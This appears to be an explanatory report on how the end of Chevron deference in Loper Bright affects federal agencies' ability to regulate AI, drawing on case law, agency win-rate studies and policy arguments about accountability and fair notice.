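# Whether Reduced Judicial Deference to Agencies Helps or Harms the Governance of Fast-Moving AI Risk

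## What was judicial deference to agencies, and what replaced it?

Judicial deference to agencies means that courts give weight to a government agency's reading of the law it administers. From 1984 to 2024, US federal courts followed a strong version called Chevron deference. If a statute was ambiguous and the responsible agency's reading was reasonable, the court accepted that reading, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades them.

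The change matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because agencies that want to regulate it often have only old statutes to work with. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase that dates from 1938. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, points out that statutes older than a technology will inevitably have gaps in how they cover it, and that Chevron deference let agencies fill those gaps. Much of the argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparably severe harm. Such harm might come from a biological weapon built with a model's help, from cyberattacks, or from a model that its developers could no longer control.

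### From statute to lawsuit

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. To make a binding rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final version with its reasons, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. People or companies that the rule harms can ask a federal court to set it aside, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs what the court may do. They can argue that the agency exceeded its powers under the statute, or that it used those powers badly, by ignoring evidence or giving poor reasons. Courts assess the second argument through arbitrary-and-capricious review. Chevron deference concerned only what the statute meant, and so how far the agency's powers went.

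Bullock explains the doctrine with a dispute over electric motors. In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" wherever such standards were feasible, economically justified and likely to save significant energy. The statute defines a small electric motor in two parts, separated by a comma. The motor must be a "NEMA general purpose alternating current single-speed induction motor" (NEMA is the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body). It must also be "built in a two-digit frame number series in accordance with" MG1-1987, a NEMA technical manual. A frame number indicates a motor's physical size and equals the height of the shaft above the motor's feet, in inches, multiplied by 16. The definition does not mention horsepower.

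The department started work in 2006, proposed a rule in November 2009 and issued the final version in March 2010. The rule covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower to 3 horsepower and gave manufacturers five years to comply. The department estimated that over 30 years it would save about 2.2 percent of the energy the US uses in one year. NEMA sued, arguing that the manual's tables class every motor above 1 horsepower as medium (and some weaker motors too, depending on their speed), and that Congress had adopted those tables along with the rest of the manual. If NEMA was right, the court would have to strike down the whole rule, because the department had counted the stronger motors when it calculated that standards were worthwhile.

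### Chevron's two steps

The doctrine took its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided to treat all the equipment in a plant as one "stationary source", which meant that a company could alter a single machine without a new permit. The Clean Air Act did not settle whether the agency could define the term this way. The Supreme Court upheld the agency using a two-step test that lower courts then applied for forty years. At step one, a court asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court went on to step two and asked whether the agency's answer was permissible. The justices reasoned that filling gaps in a statute involves policy, that judges are not experts in the field, and that agencies answer to an elected president.

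In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), a three-judge Fourth Circuit panel applied both steps to the motor rule. At step one, the majority found no unambiguous horsepower limit in the definition. Congress had placed the reference to the manual right after the words about frame size, and by an ordinary rule of grammar a qualifying phrase applies to the words just before it. Congress had also set an express range of 1 to 200 horsepower for larger motors in the same Act, which showed that it could write an explicit limit when it wanted one. NEMA also cited a House committee report that spoke of motors "of less than one horsepower", but the majority gave this little weight, partly because it would have excluded some 1-horsepower motors that NEMA itself accepted as small.

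At step two the majority asked whether the department's choice was reasonable. The department's staff had searched manufacturers' catalogs and found motors of up to 3 horsepower, in two-digit frames, on sale as general-purpose motors. The majority thought it sensible to regulate what the industry actually sold, and upheld the rule.

The majority deliberately did not hold that this was the only permissible reading. Environmental groups had pressed for a broader rule that included motors with enclosed housings, and the majority left that question open so that the department could return to it. Under Chevron deference, an agency could move from one reasonable reading to another as conditions changed. Judge Shedd dissented, finding that the statute clearly limited small motors to 1 horsepower or less and that motor technology developed since 1992 could not enlarge the department's authority.

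Chevron deference applied mainly to interpretations that an agency had adopted through notice-and-comment rulemaking or a formal hearing, and the Supreme Court itself last relied on it in 2016. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin write in *After Chevron* that it changed the result only in the fairly narrow class of cases where a court disagreed with the agency's interpretation but considered it reasonable.

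### The best reading

In Loper Bright, some fishing operators sued a federal fisheries agency for making them pay for the observers who monitored their fishing. An appeals court ruled for the agency under Chevron, but the Supreme Court threw out that judgment and overruled Chevron by six votes to three. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court must "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act prescribes lenient review for an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but not for questions of law. Chevron had rested on a presumption that when Congress left a statute unclear, it wanted the agency to settle the matter. The majority called this a fiction because many ambiguities are unintentional. In its view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when it is enacted, and no other reading is permissible.

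The majority did not set out a numbered test to replace the two steps. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) pieced together an order of inquiry from 91 decisions, but warned that nothing systematic has emerged and that judges differ a good deal in rigor.

A judge who follows that order starts with precedent. The Supreme Court left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, so a new challenge to the motor rule in the Fourth Circuit would probably fail because of the 2011 judgment. It is less certain how long such judgments will last. Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy*, likens them to holders of visas "of uncertain duration".

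If the motor rule were new, however, the judge would next ask whether the text is clear. It is odd that this question survives from Chevron's step one, because the Supreme Court had just complained that ambiguity has no workable definition. Judge Shedd would stop there and strike the rule down.

A judge who found the definition ambiguous would then ask whether Congress had left the choice to the department. Delegated discretion is a choice that a statute gives an agency, within limits that courts enforce. The motor statute gives the department some discretion by letting it judge whether a standard is "economically justified." But that discretion concerns whether to have standards and how strict to make them, not what counts as a small motor, which Congress defined itself.

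The judge would have to find the best reading, using grammar, context, dictionaries and perhaps the committee report. Bullock expected lawsuits like NEMA's to succeed more often under this test. Either side could have won the motor case under it. In 2011 the majority only had to find that the definition did not rule out the department's reading, but it also called that reading "strongly supported" by the ordinary tools of interpretation, so the same two judges might well have found it best. If one more judge on the panel had agreed with Shedd, the court would have struck down the rule, however sensible the department's study of the market had been.

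That study might still have carried some weight. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 case about whether employees' waiting time counted as work, the Supreme Court allowed judges to respect an agency's reading to the extent that its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency warranted. This approach, known as *Skidmore* respect, survived *Loper Bright*. The department could have pointed to four years of work and a pile of catalogs, but its consistency was easier to challenge. In 2006 it wrote that two-digit frames included motors of up to 3 horsepower; in 2007 it described the manual as identifying small motors with ratings of up to 1 horsepower; and in 2009 it agreed with NEMA that the manual applied to "all facets" of the definition. The majority reconciled these statements, while the dissent accused the department of changing its position once it was in court. The reading also came 14 years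 after the statute, and courts give the most respect to readings from about the time of enactment.

Lower courts disagree about the role of Skidmore respect. Goodwin and Holm found that some judges treat it as optional, others treat it as compulsory, and a few count its factors against the agency. In *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit doubted that it could make any difference, since the best reading prevails without it and any other reading has no persuasive force. Sohoni's account suggests that it can, because a judge may learn from the agency's experience which reading is best, even where someone new to the subject would have read the words alone differently.

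### When Congress lets the agency define the term

Bullock imagines a version of the motor case in which the statute gives the department broad discretion to define "small electric motor" according to its own view of which motors need regulating. A court would then have no reason to search for the best meaning of "small". The best reading of such a statute is that the department chooses the definition, so the court would decide only whether the department stayed within the limits of its discretion.

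In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court gave examples of statutes that delegate discretion to agencies. One lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define a "substantial safety hazard". Some let an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Goodwin and Holm think it unclear whether the list is complete, and Sohoni observes that none of the listed statutes uses a special formula to delegate. The breadth of this category will largely determine how much of their old flexibility agencies keep. Since 2024, agencies have done better in court in cases about such statutes than in any others.

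The Sixth Circuit applied the method to another of the Supreme Court's examples in *United States Department of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services, Inc* (2026). Federal law exempts some workers who provide companionship to elderly or infirm people from minimum-wage and overtime rules, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations" of the Secretary of Labor. In 1975 the Labor Department let outside care companies use the exemption. In 2013, after home care had grown into a large and more skilled industry, the department stopped them. The court asked whether Congress could constitutionally delegate the decision, what the limits of that delegation were, and whether the department had reasoned properly within them. The department won, although it had reversed a rule it had kept for nearly forty years. A second exemption, for live-in domestic workers, lacks the words about defining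 terms, but the majority held that the delegation also covered it where the two exemptions overlap.

Such a power still has limits. Mayfield concerned the Labor Department's authority to "define and delimit" who counts as an executive, administrative or professional employee. The department had used it to count only employees with a salary of at least $684 a week. The Fifth Circuit upheld the requirement because pay is a fairly good indicator of that kind of status. It added that a criterion would raise serious questions if it had no rational relationship to the statute, or if its scope differed so much from the statute's that it effectively replaced what Congress had written.

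By that logic, an Energy Department with power to define small motors could set the cutoff at 1 horsepower or 3, and could change it later if it gave good reasons. It would struggle to defend a definition that included 150-horsepower machines. Bullock's parallel example for AI is a law that authorizes the Commerce Department to define "frontier model". The most capable models change from year to year, so the power to revise a definition would matter more for AI than for motors.

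### What did not change

*Loper Bright* did not change arbitrary-and-capricious review. If NEMA had argued that the department miscalculated the energy savings, the decision would make no difference to the case. A court can also accept an agency's reading of a statute and still strike down its rule because the agency's reasoning was poor. The Supreme Court restated the division between the two kinds of review in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about environmental reviews. In a passage that Walters quotes in *Janus-Faced Interpretation*, the Court said that judges review an agency's reading of a statute "de novo", or afresh, but typically apply the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard when an agency exercises discretion that a statute grants. The boundary is not always obvious. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the environmental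 statute in that case does not expressly grant discretion over every part of a review, yet the Court told judges not to "micromanage agency choices" within a broad zone of reasonableness.

Congress can still delegate explicitly. It can probably also order courts to defer, either across the board or for named provisions of a single law, because the majority in Loper Bright relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can amend, and not on the Constitution. This power is less secure than the power to delegate. Justice Thomas wrote separately that Chevron deference violates the separation of powers whatever a statute provides, and Bamberger and colleagues read the majority opinion itself as a hint that Congress could not take legal interpretation away from the courts. For a drafter who wants to give an agency flexibility, a clause that lets the agency define a term is therefore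 legally safer than one that tells judges to accept its interpretations.

The decision also does not cover state law. The Administrative Procedure Act governs federal agencies, and each state decides how far its courts defer to its agencies. Loper Bright affects a state AI statute only indirectly, for example when a federal agency claims the power to displace it.

Three other Supreme Court doctrines come up in the same debates. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Under *Corner Post* (2024), the time limit for challenging even an old rule starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issued it. *Jarkesy* (2024) bars the Securities and Exchange Commission from seeking civil penalties for fraud before its in-house judges, because defendants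 have a right to a jury.

### The dispute

Supporters of ending Chevron deference argue that judges should decide what the law means and that elected legislators should make the major policy choices. Justice Gorsuch adds that people need fair notice of the rules they live under. Opponents respond that agencies know more than judges and act faster than Congress, and Justice Kagan used AI as an example at oral argument in January 2024. Some scholars expect less change than either side does, because courts can find that many statutes delegate authority to agencies and can still respect agency expertise without calling it deference. On AI, people's views of the decision tend to depend on how much federal regulation they want. Bullock expected it to lead to fewer and less aggressive rules, which appeals to those who favor light regulation and worries those who think advanced AI is unsafe without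 a strong federal response.

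## Have agencies lost more often in court since 2024?

Agencies have probably lost more often since 2024, but it is unclear how much more often and how much Loper Bright contributed. Federal agencies won 57 percent of cases in one count covering the first 14 months after the decision, while the figure usually quoted for the Chevron years is above 70 percent. However, the two figures measure somewhat different things, and a much longer historical series shows agencies winning at about the same rate regardless of the doctrine in force.

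These figures are agency win rates, the share of reviewed cases in which the court agrees with the agency's reading of the statute. A court that agrees with that reading can still set aside the rule as arbitrary and capricious.

### The record under Chevron

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) is the usual baseline. Barnett and Walker searched for every published federal appeals court decision from 2003 to 2013 that referred to Chevron, and found 1,558 instances in which a court had reviewed an agency's interpretation. The courts upheld 71 percent of these interpretations. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when the court applied Chevron deference, 56 percent when it applied the weaker Skidmore deference, and 38.5 percent when it interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency.

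Nearly all the advantage came at step two. Courts that applied Chevron settled 30 percent of the disputes at step one, by finding the statute clear, and agencies won 39 percent of those. The other 70 percent went to step two because the court found the statute ambiguous, and agencies won 93.8 percent of those.

The gap between 77 and 56 percent may overstate how much Chevron deference helped agencies. Judges had some choice about which standard to apply, and they may have tended to choose Chevron when they already agreed with the agency's reading. The gap was also much smaller at the Supreme Court. Barnett and Walker cite an earlier study by Eskridge and Baer, covering 1984 to 2006, in which agencies won 76.2 percent of cases there under Chevron, 73.5 percent under Skidmore and 66 percent without deference.

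Results also varied widely between agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) won 82.5 percent of its cases, while the Energy Department won 45.5 percent. Courts applied Chevron to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) interpretations only 36.4 percent of the time, the lowest share for any agency that Barnett and Walker report. The FTC is an obvious candidate to police AI products, and it had less deference to lose than most agencies.

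### Ninety-one cases

Agencies won 52 of the 91 lower court cases that Goodwin and Holm studied. The results varied a great deal depending on the grounds for the court's decision.

| Ground of decision | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute delegated discretion to the agency | 18 | 16 | 89% |
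| The court looked for the best reading | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(Goodwin and Holm print 19 percent for the cases with unambiguous text, but 4 out of 19 is 21 percent.)

Two results in this table resemble those of the Chevron years. Agencies also did badly then when a court found the text clear, and with only 19 recent cases, chance could easily account for the drop from 39 to 21 percent. Where a court finds delegated discretion, agencies win almost as often as they used to at step two. The big change is in cases where the statute is ambiguous but does not delegate. Under Chevron, an agency almost always won once a court found ambiguity. Now it must persuade the judge that its reading is the best one, and it succeeds a little more than half the time. Skidmore respect made no visible difference. Courts used it in 15 of these 49 cases, and agencies won eight of those.

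Much therefore depends on whether the court finds a delegation, which judges have some freedom to decide. Goodwin and Holm point to terms such as "offense" and "crime of child abuse" that courts could arguably have treated as delegations but did not. A judge inclined to side with the agency may also be more willing to find that Congress gave it discretion, so the 89 percent may partly reflect judges' initial views of the agency's case.

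If the 91 cases were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 57 percent rate would run from about 47 to 67 percent. That range excludes Barnett and Walker's overall rate of 71 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But it includes both 50 and 65 percent, which would suggest quite different prospects for an agency deciding whether to risk a new rule. For the 18 cases about delegated discretion, the interval is wider, from about 67 to 97 percent.

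The agency win rates are hard to compare, which is a bigger problem than sample size. Goodwin and Holm quote Barnett and Walker's 77.4 percent, but that figure covers only disputes in which the court had decided to apply Chevron. Goodwin and Holm's own 57 percent covers every case in their set, whatever the ground for the decision, so Barnett and Walker's overall rate of 71 percent is a closer match. Even that comparison mixes units, because Barnett and Walker counted interpretations in published appeals decisions that mentioned Chevron, while Goodwin and Holm counted whole cases that engaged with Loper Bright.

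The two sets are also more than ten years apart, and Chevron was losing influence during that time. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) finds that the share of appeals court agency cases citing it fell for at least a decade before 2024. Agencies may already have been winning less than 71 percent of their cases by the spring of 2024, so some of the drop may have come before Loper Bright.

Still, the doctrine has clearly changed the result of particular cases. *Loper Bright in Action* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, 2025) describes one in which the Restaurant Law Center, an industry group, challenged a Labor Department rule. The trial court upheld the rule under Chevron, but the appeals court heard the case after Loper Bright and vacated the rule.

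### What to make of 57 percent

Goodwin and Holm work with the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation. In the center's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* (2026), Goodwin takes the lower win rate as a sign of "a significant increase in judicial second-guessing." Goodwin also calls Loper Bright anti-democratic, because voters can punish a president for an agency's choices but cannot punish a judge.

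Mulvey (2026), in *De Novo Review Is Working*, replied a month later for Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the end of Chevron. He does not dispute the count. He argues that the decision was meant to lower the win rate, since Chevron encouraged agencies to exceed the powers Congress had given them. He also objects to the idea that a court must find a statute ambiguous before looking for its best reading, because he finds no such step in the Supreme Court's opinion. He thinks the fall to 57 percent is hardly a massive shift, because that is close to the rate before 1984.

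That last claim needs correcting, because Goodwin and Holm compare their figure with cases in which courts used Skidmore during the Chevron era, not with cases from before it. Older data do give Mulvey some support. Stiglitz cites a study by Schuck and Elliott in which appeals courts affirmed agencies 55 percent of the time in 1965 and 61 percent in 1975, compared with 81 percent in 1985. Those figures cover every kind of agency decision, including disputes about facts, so they are only a rough guide.

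The disagreement about overreach is harder to resolve with numbers. If agencies do lose an extra 14 cases in every hundred, those might be cases in which the agency stretched its statute and Chevron would have let it do so. They might equally be cases in which the agency understood a technical scheme better than the judge did. The win rate would be the same either way, so telling the two apart would mean reviewing the lost cases one at a time.

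Government lawyers say little has changed over the same period. In January 2026 Lindsay Clayton, who helps run tax litigation at the Justice Department, told a conference that agency win rates were "pretty consistent, at least so far," at around 60 percent, as Shaw (2026) reports in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*. A department attorney said the same day that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, according to Lucero (2026) in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*. The department defends agencies in court, so it has some reason to sound confident. But 60 percent is well within the margin of error of 57 percent, so the two sides largely agree on how often agencies win now and disagree about how often they won before.

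### New rules and old ones

Courts seem to have treated new rules much more harshly than other agency actions, so a single average may be misleading. In *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, Craig (2025) reviewed the federal decisions that cited Loper Bright in its first six months, including 111 from the appeals courts and 121 from trial courts that discussed it seriously. Courts struck down new rules almost 84 percent of the time, but upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60 percent of the time.

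The 84 percent is alarming for anyone who wants agencies to write rules for AI, but Loper Bright did not cause all of it. Craig thinks many of the rules would have lost in court anyway. One was a 2024 Education Department rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination in schools to gender identity. Federal judges in Louisiana and Kentucky ruled against it in mid-June 2024, about two weeks before Loper Bright. The Louisiana judge found that Congress had not clearly authorized the rule, and the Kentucky judge found the statute clear at Chevron's step one. A Kansas judge ruled against it on July 2 and relied on Loper Bright, but had apparently been ready to rely on the major questions doctrine instead. Opponents also challenged the rule in several courts at once, so one unpopular policy could produce several losses.

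An older interpretation fared better, even though it extended a statute to a new technology. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 let the FCC protect "residential telephone subscribers" from telemarketing, when most home telephones were landlines. In 2003 the FCC presumed that cellphone users who joined the national do-not-call list were residential subscribers too. Defendants in telemarketing lawsuits challenged that presumption after Loper Bright, and federal judges in New York, California and Ohio rejected their arguments. The New York judge read the statute independently and reasoned that "residential" describes the subscriber, not the device. The California judge held that Congress had given the FCC discretion to fill in the law's details.

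Both of those judges gave weight to the presumption's two-decade history. Craig wonders whether courts would have accepted it so readily as a new rule in 2024. An AI rule would not have the advantage of age. Barnett and Walker found the same preference for older interpretations under Chevron. Long-standing interpretations won 82.3 percent of the time, new ones 65.9 percent, and ones that contradicted the agency's earlier position 59.8 percent.

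In health law, a field full of technical rules, Loper Bright changed little in its first year. Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen (2026), in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, found more than 4,000 citations of the decision in court opinions and filings, but only a few hundred came from litigation involving a federal health agency. Most courts that cited the decision mentioned it only in passing or said it made no difference. Some litigants tried to reopen questions that courts had settled under Chevron, such as the conditions on federal family planning grants, but these cases were mostly governed by precedents that still applied or decided on other grounds.

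Gluck and colleagues offer two explanations. First, courts had begun to drift away from Chevron years earlier, so overturning it changed less. Second, the Trump administration stopped defending several of its predecessor's rules, which ended those cases before an appeals court could address Loper Bright.

### Does the doctrine matter at all?

Stiglitz's longer history gives a reason to doubt that deference rules have much effect on how often agencies win. The study draws on about 500,000 published federal decisions since 1875. Four law students read hundreds of cases and recorded whether the court had accepted the agency's interpretation, and Stiglitz used their answers to train language models that classified the rest. Since 1920, agencies have won 58 percent of their cases in the appeals courts on average. The average was about 60 percent both before 1937, when courts in theory deferred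 least, and under Chevron.

Many other things changed over that time, so Stiglitz also compared cases from shorter periods on either side of the 1984 decision, from five years to forty. Some of these comparisons followed the same judges and agencies before and after the decision, to check that new appointments did not explain the result. For the appeals courts, all but one of the estimates ruled out an effect of five percentage points.

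Stiglitz suggests that, whatever the doctrine, judges usually go along with the agency because they lack the time and staff to work through most cases from scratch, but can find a way to rule against it when they care enough about a case. Justice Blackmun's copy of the draft Chevron opinion has "Whew!" on the first page, possibly because he was relieved at not having to master the Clean Air Act.

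This is a serious challenge to the idea that Loper Bright must have caused agencies to lose many cases, but it has weaknesses. The models misclassify some opinions, and random errors of that kind tend to make real differences look smaller. The data end in 2020. An agency can also respond to deference by taking bigger legal risks, which would keep its win rate flat even if judges had become more lenient. Stiglitz accepts that agencies may lose more often after 2024, but doubts that the change in doctrine will be the cause.

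*Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (Desai, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the opinion itself. Desai calls the decision "an expressive act", meaning that the Court wanted to declare that judges have the last word on the law more than it wanted to change how cases come out. The majority argued from general principles and named no interpretation that courts had wrongly upheld under Chevron, although one would expect it to have a few in mind if it thought agencies were out of control. It also left room for delegated discretion and Skidmore respect, which let judges consider much of what they considered before. Agencies still know more than judges about their subjects, and neither courts nor lawyers have suddenly gained the capacity to handle many more challenges.

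In *The Great Unsettling* (2025), Coglianese and Walters expect more disruption. In a passage that Desai quotes, they argue that the decision's impact depends on how courts resolve its ambiguities and "on how other institutions and actors respond". If agencies, companies and members of Congress all act as though the law has changed, much will change even if judges keep ruling roughly as before. Desai partly agrees. He claims only that the direct effects will be small, and he warns that an overwrought response could do more damage than the decision itself.

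According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025), courts will take several more years to settle their disagreement over Skidmore respect alone. The 57 percent figure does not show whether Desai or Coglianese and Walters are right. It is low enough to suggest that something changed, but the effect may be modest.

*Beaird v. United States*, a criminal case now before the Supreme Court, may show how far the justices want to take the rejection of deference. It concerns the US Sentencing Commission's official commentary on its federal sentencing guidelines. Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), judges must follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline it explains. Appeals courts disagree about whether that is still the law, as the law firm Baker Donelson explains in *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines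 Commentary*. Some now follow the commentary only where the guideline is genuinely ambiguous. The Justice Department has joined the defendant in asking the Court to throw out the lower court's judgment, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend *Stinson*.

At argument on October 13, 2026, the justices seemed skeptical of ending deference to the commentary, and some worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Gorsuch feared a ruling for deference would leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions, but that his colleagues appeared less troubled. The Court had not ruled by December 2, 2026, and Baker Donelson expects a decision by June 2027. Neither outcome would bring Chevron back, because the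 case concerns an agency's explanation of its own guidelines, not a statute. But a ruling that keeps Stinson would show that the Court is willing to accept binding deference in some areas.

### What win rates miss

A court can only rule on something an agency has done, so if an agency drops an idea because its lawyers expect to lose, the win rate is not affected.

Stiglitz's model of agency behavior illustrates the problem. Suppose an agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gains *x* from a reading of boldness *x* if it wins in court, and nothing if it loses. Each judge accepts readings up to some personal limit. These limits are spread evenly along the scale, and the agency does not know which judge it will get. A reading of boldness *x* therefore has a probability of 1 − *x* of surviving, and the agency's expected gain is *x*(1 − *x*). This is highest at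 *x* = 0.5, where the agency wins half its cases.

Now suppose deference makes every judge accept readings 0.2 bolder than before. The expected gain becomes *x*(1.2 − *x*), so the agency moves up to 0.6 and wins 60 percent of its cases, compared with the 70 percent it would have won by staying at 0.5. The win rate therefore reflects only half of the benefit of deference, because the other half has gone into bolder readings.

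When deference is taken away again, rules that the agency wrote at 0.6 win only 40 percent of the time. Once the agency goes back to writing rules at 0.5, it wins 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that losses may be unusually heavy in the first years after Loper Bright, while courts are reviewing rules from the Chevron era, and that win rates may later recover. Agencies would then be winning more because they were attempting less, not because they had regained their old powers.

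Agencies show signs of adjusting. Shamik Trivedi, a lawyer in the Treasury's tax policy office, said at the January 2026 conference that since Loper Bright, the Treasury has begun explaining its legal authority at the start of a rule's preamble. This is a change in drafting and does not show that the Treasury has given up on any rule. Nobody has a good count of the rules that agencies have abandoned or never proposed.

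Even finished rules are often missing from the statistics. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, on the blog *Notice & Comment*, describe a study of all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration, most of which were never challenged in court. Stiglitz assumes that about four in five important interpretations end up in court, but that guess rests largely on an old internal review at the Environmental Protection Agency. Other rules end because an administration stops defending them. The Food and Drug Administration did not appeal a trial court's ruling that it had no authority to regulate laboratory-developed tests. That ruling counts as one loss in a win rate, the same as a prisoner's successful complaint about credits toward early release, although it removed a whole class of medical products from the agency's authority.

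## Does less deference make AI policy more accountable?

Supporters of Loper Bright care mainly about who makes the law, so a lower agency win rate does not trouble them much. The decision makes it clearer who is responsible for what a statute means, but not who is responsible when an AI system causes harm that no rule covers.

### The democratic case

The argument starts from the Constitution's separation of powers, under which Congress makes laws, the president carries them out, and the courts judge disputes about them. Justice Thomas argued in his Supreme Court concurrence that Chevron deference broke this arrangement. In his view, an agency that settles an ambiguous phrase is either interpreting the law, which is the courts' job, or making policy, which is the job of Congress, whose members voters can remove.

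Critics of Chevron also think it let legislators avoid taking a position on the hardest part of a law. The 1984 opinion acknowledged that Congress might leave a gap because neither side could assemble a majority, so both "decided to take their chances with" the agency. Justice Kagan regards such gaps as a normal part of legislating.

Under judicial deference, agencies could stretch old statutes to new uses, as the fisheries agency did with the observer fees in Loper Bright. A 1976 law imposed the fees in certain cases, such as on foreign vessels, but the agency later ran short of money and decided to charge American vessels outside those categories too. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who supports the Loper Bright ruling, describes this in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* and adds that federal regulation of drones and self-driving cars also relied on deference, at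 least implicitly.

Supporters of less deference conclude that if judges read statutes for themselves, an agency with doubtful authority has to go back to Congress. Marci Harris, a former congressional staffer, writes in The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025), "If lawmakers want regulations to stand, they must write clearer laws."

Deference probably didn't make laws vague, though. Congress wrote the FTC's statute long before *Chevron*. The Third Circuit traced the statute's history in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), a case about hotel cybersecurity. In 1914 Congress banned "unfair methods of competition". A Senate committee had considered listing the forbidden practices, but decided that even if it listed 20, businesses could invent others. Courts then limited the phrase to practices that hurt competitors, so in 1938 Congress added a ban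 on unfair or deceptive practices to protect consumers.

The FTC worked out what "unfair" meant, mostly case by case. In 1964 it announced that it would consider, among other things, whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". In the 1970s it used its power in a controversial campaign to regulate advertising to children. Congress asked for clarification, the FTC adopted a narrower test in 1980, and Congress wrote that test into the statute in 1994. A practice now counts as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

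Seventy years before Chevron, Congress therefore chose a vague phrase to catch practices that nobody had thought of yet. It would have the same reason to write a vague AI law today. Legislators can also rein in an agency after the fact, as they did here, although they did not finish until 1994.

### Fair notice

In his Supreme Court concurrence, Justice Gorsuch was more concerned with the people who have to obey the law. He thought they should be able to learn what it requires by reading it, and that courts protect them by giving its words the meaning a reasonable reader would have found when Congress passed it. Under Chevron, he wrote, "The reasonable bureaucrat always wins," and the bureaucrat can change his mind after every election. He compared this to the Roman emperor Caligula posting his laws so high, and in such small print, that ordinary people could not be sure what they required.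 He also thought deference undermined the rule of lenity, by which courts resolve ambiguities in penal laws in favor of the accused.

One of his examples was Thomas Buffington, an Air Force veteran with a disability pension. When Buffington returned to active service, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended his payments, as the statute allowed while he received active-service pay. But the department's regulation also required veterans to file a form before payments could resume, which a veteran who had read only the statute would not have expected. Buffington did not know about the requirement, applied late and lost some of the money. The courts upheld the regulation as a permissible reading of the statute, even if it was not the best one.

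Gorsuch accepted that sophisticated companies can often keep up with new interpretations and lobby for the ones they want. His argument therefore has less force for the largest AI developers than for small firms. It also depends on agencies often changing their interpretations. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) found that agencies rarely reversed readings a court had upheld.

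### An AI developer and the FTC

If a developer releases a model and criminals use it to break into people's bank accounts, the FTC could charge the developer with an unfair practice for releasing the model without adequate safeguards. How the court reads the statute determines what the developer could have known beforehand about its legal obligations.

Before 2024, the FTC might have set out the safeguards it considered necessary in a rule or formal decision, and a court applying Chevron could have accepted requirements stricter than its own reading of the statute. The developer would have had to follow the commission's announcements as well as study the statute. But it would have had some protection in return. The Third Circuit explained that where courts defer, companies have a right to know with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency requires. This is partly because an agency can demand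 more than the best reading of the statute would, and partly because agencies are harder to predict than courts. Agencies may rely on technical expertise and political values, while courts use methods of interpretation that a company's lawyers can apply in advance.

This reasoning supports Gorsuch's view that independent courts give people better notice, but the result of the case complicates that view. According to the FTC, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and use easily guessed passwords. In at least one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros". Wyndham replied that it had no fair notice of the specific security standards it had to meet. It also insisted, seven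 times by the court's count, that no FTC interpretation deserved deference.

The judges accepted Wyndham's premise that they would be reading the statute themselves. They reasoned that the company was therefore entitled only to fair notice of what the statute required, not to ascertainable certainty about the FTC's views. JD Supra's *Third Circuit Not Hospitable to Wyndham* quotes their holding that notice is sufficient if a company "can reasonably foresee that a court could construe its conduct" as a violation. For guidance, companies could look at the FTC's 2007 handbook on protecting personal information and its complaints against other firms.

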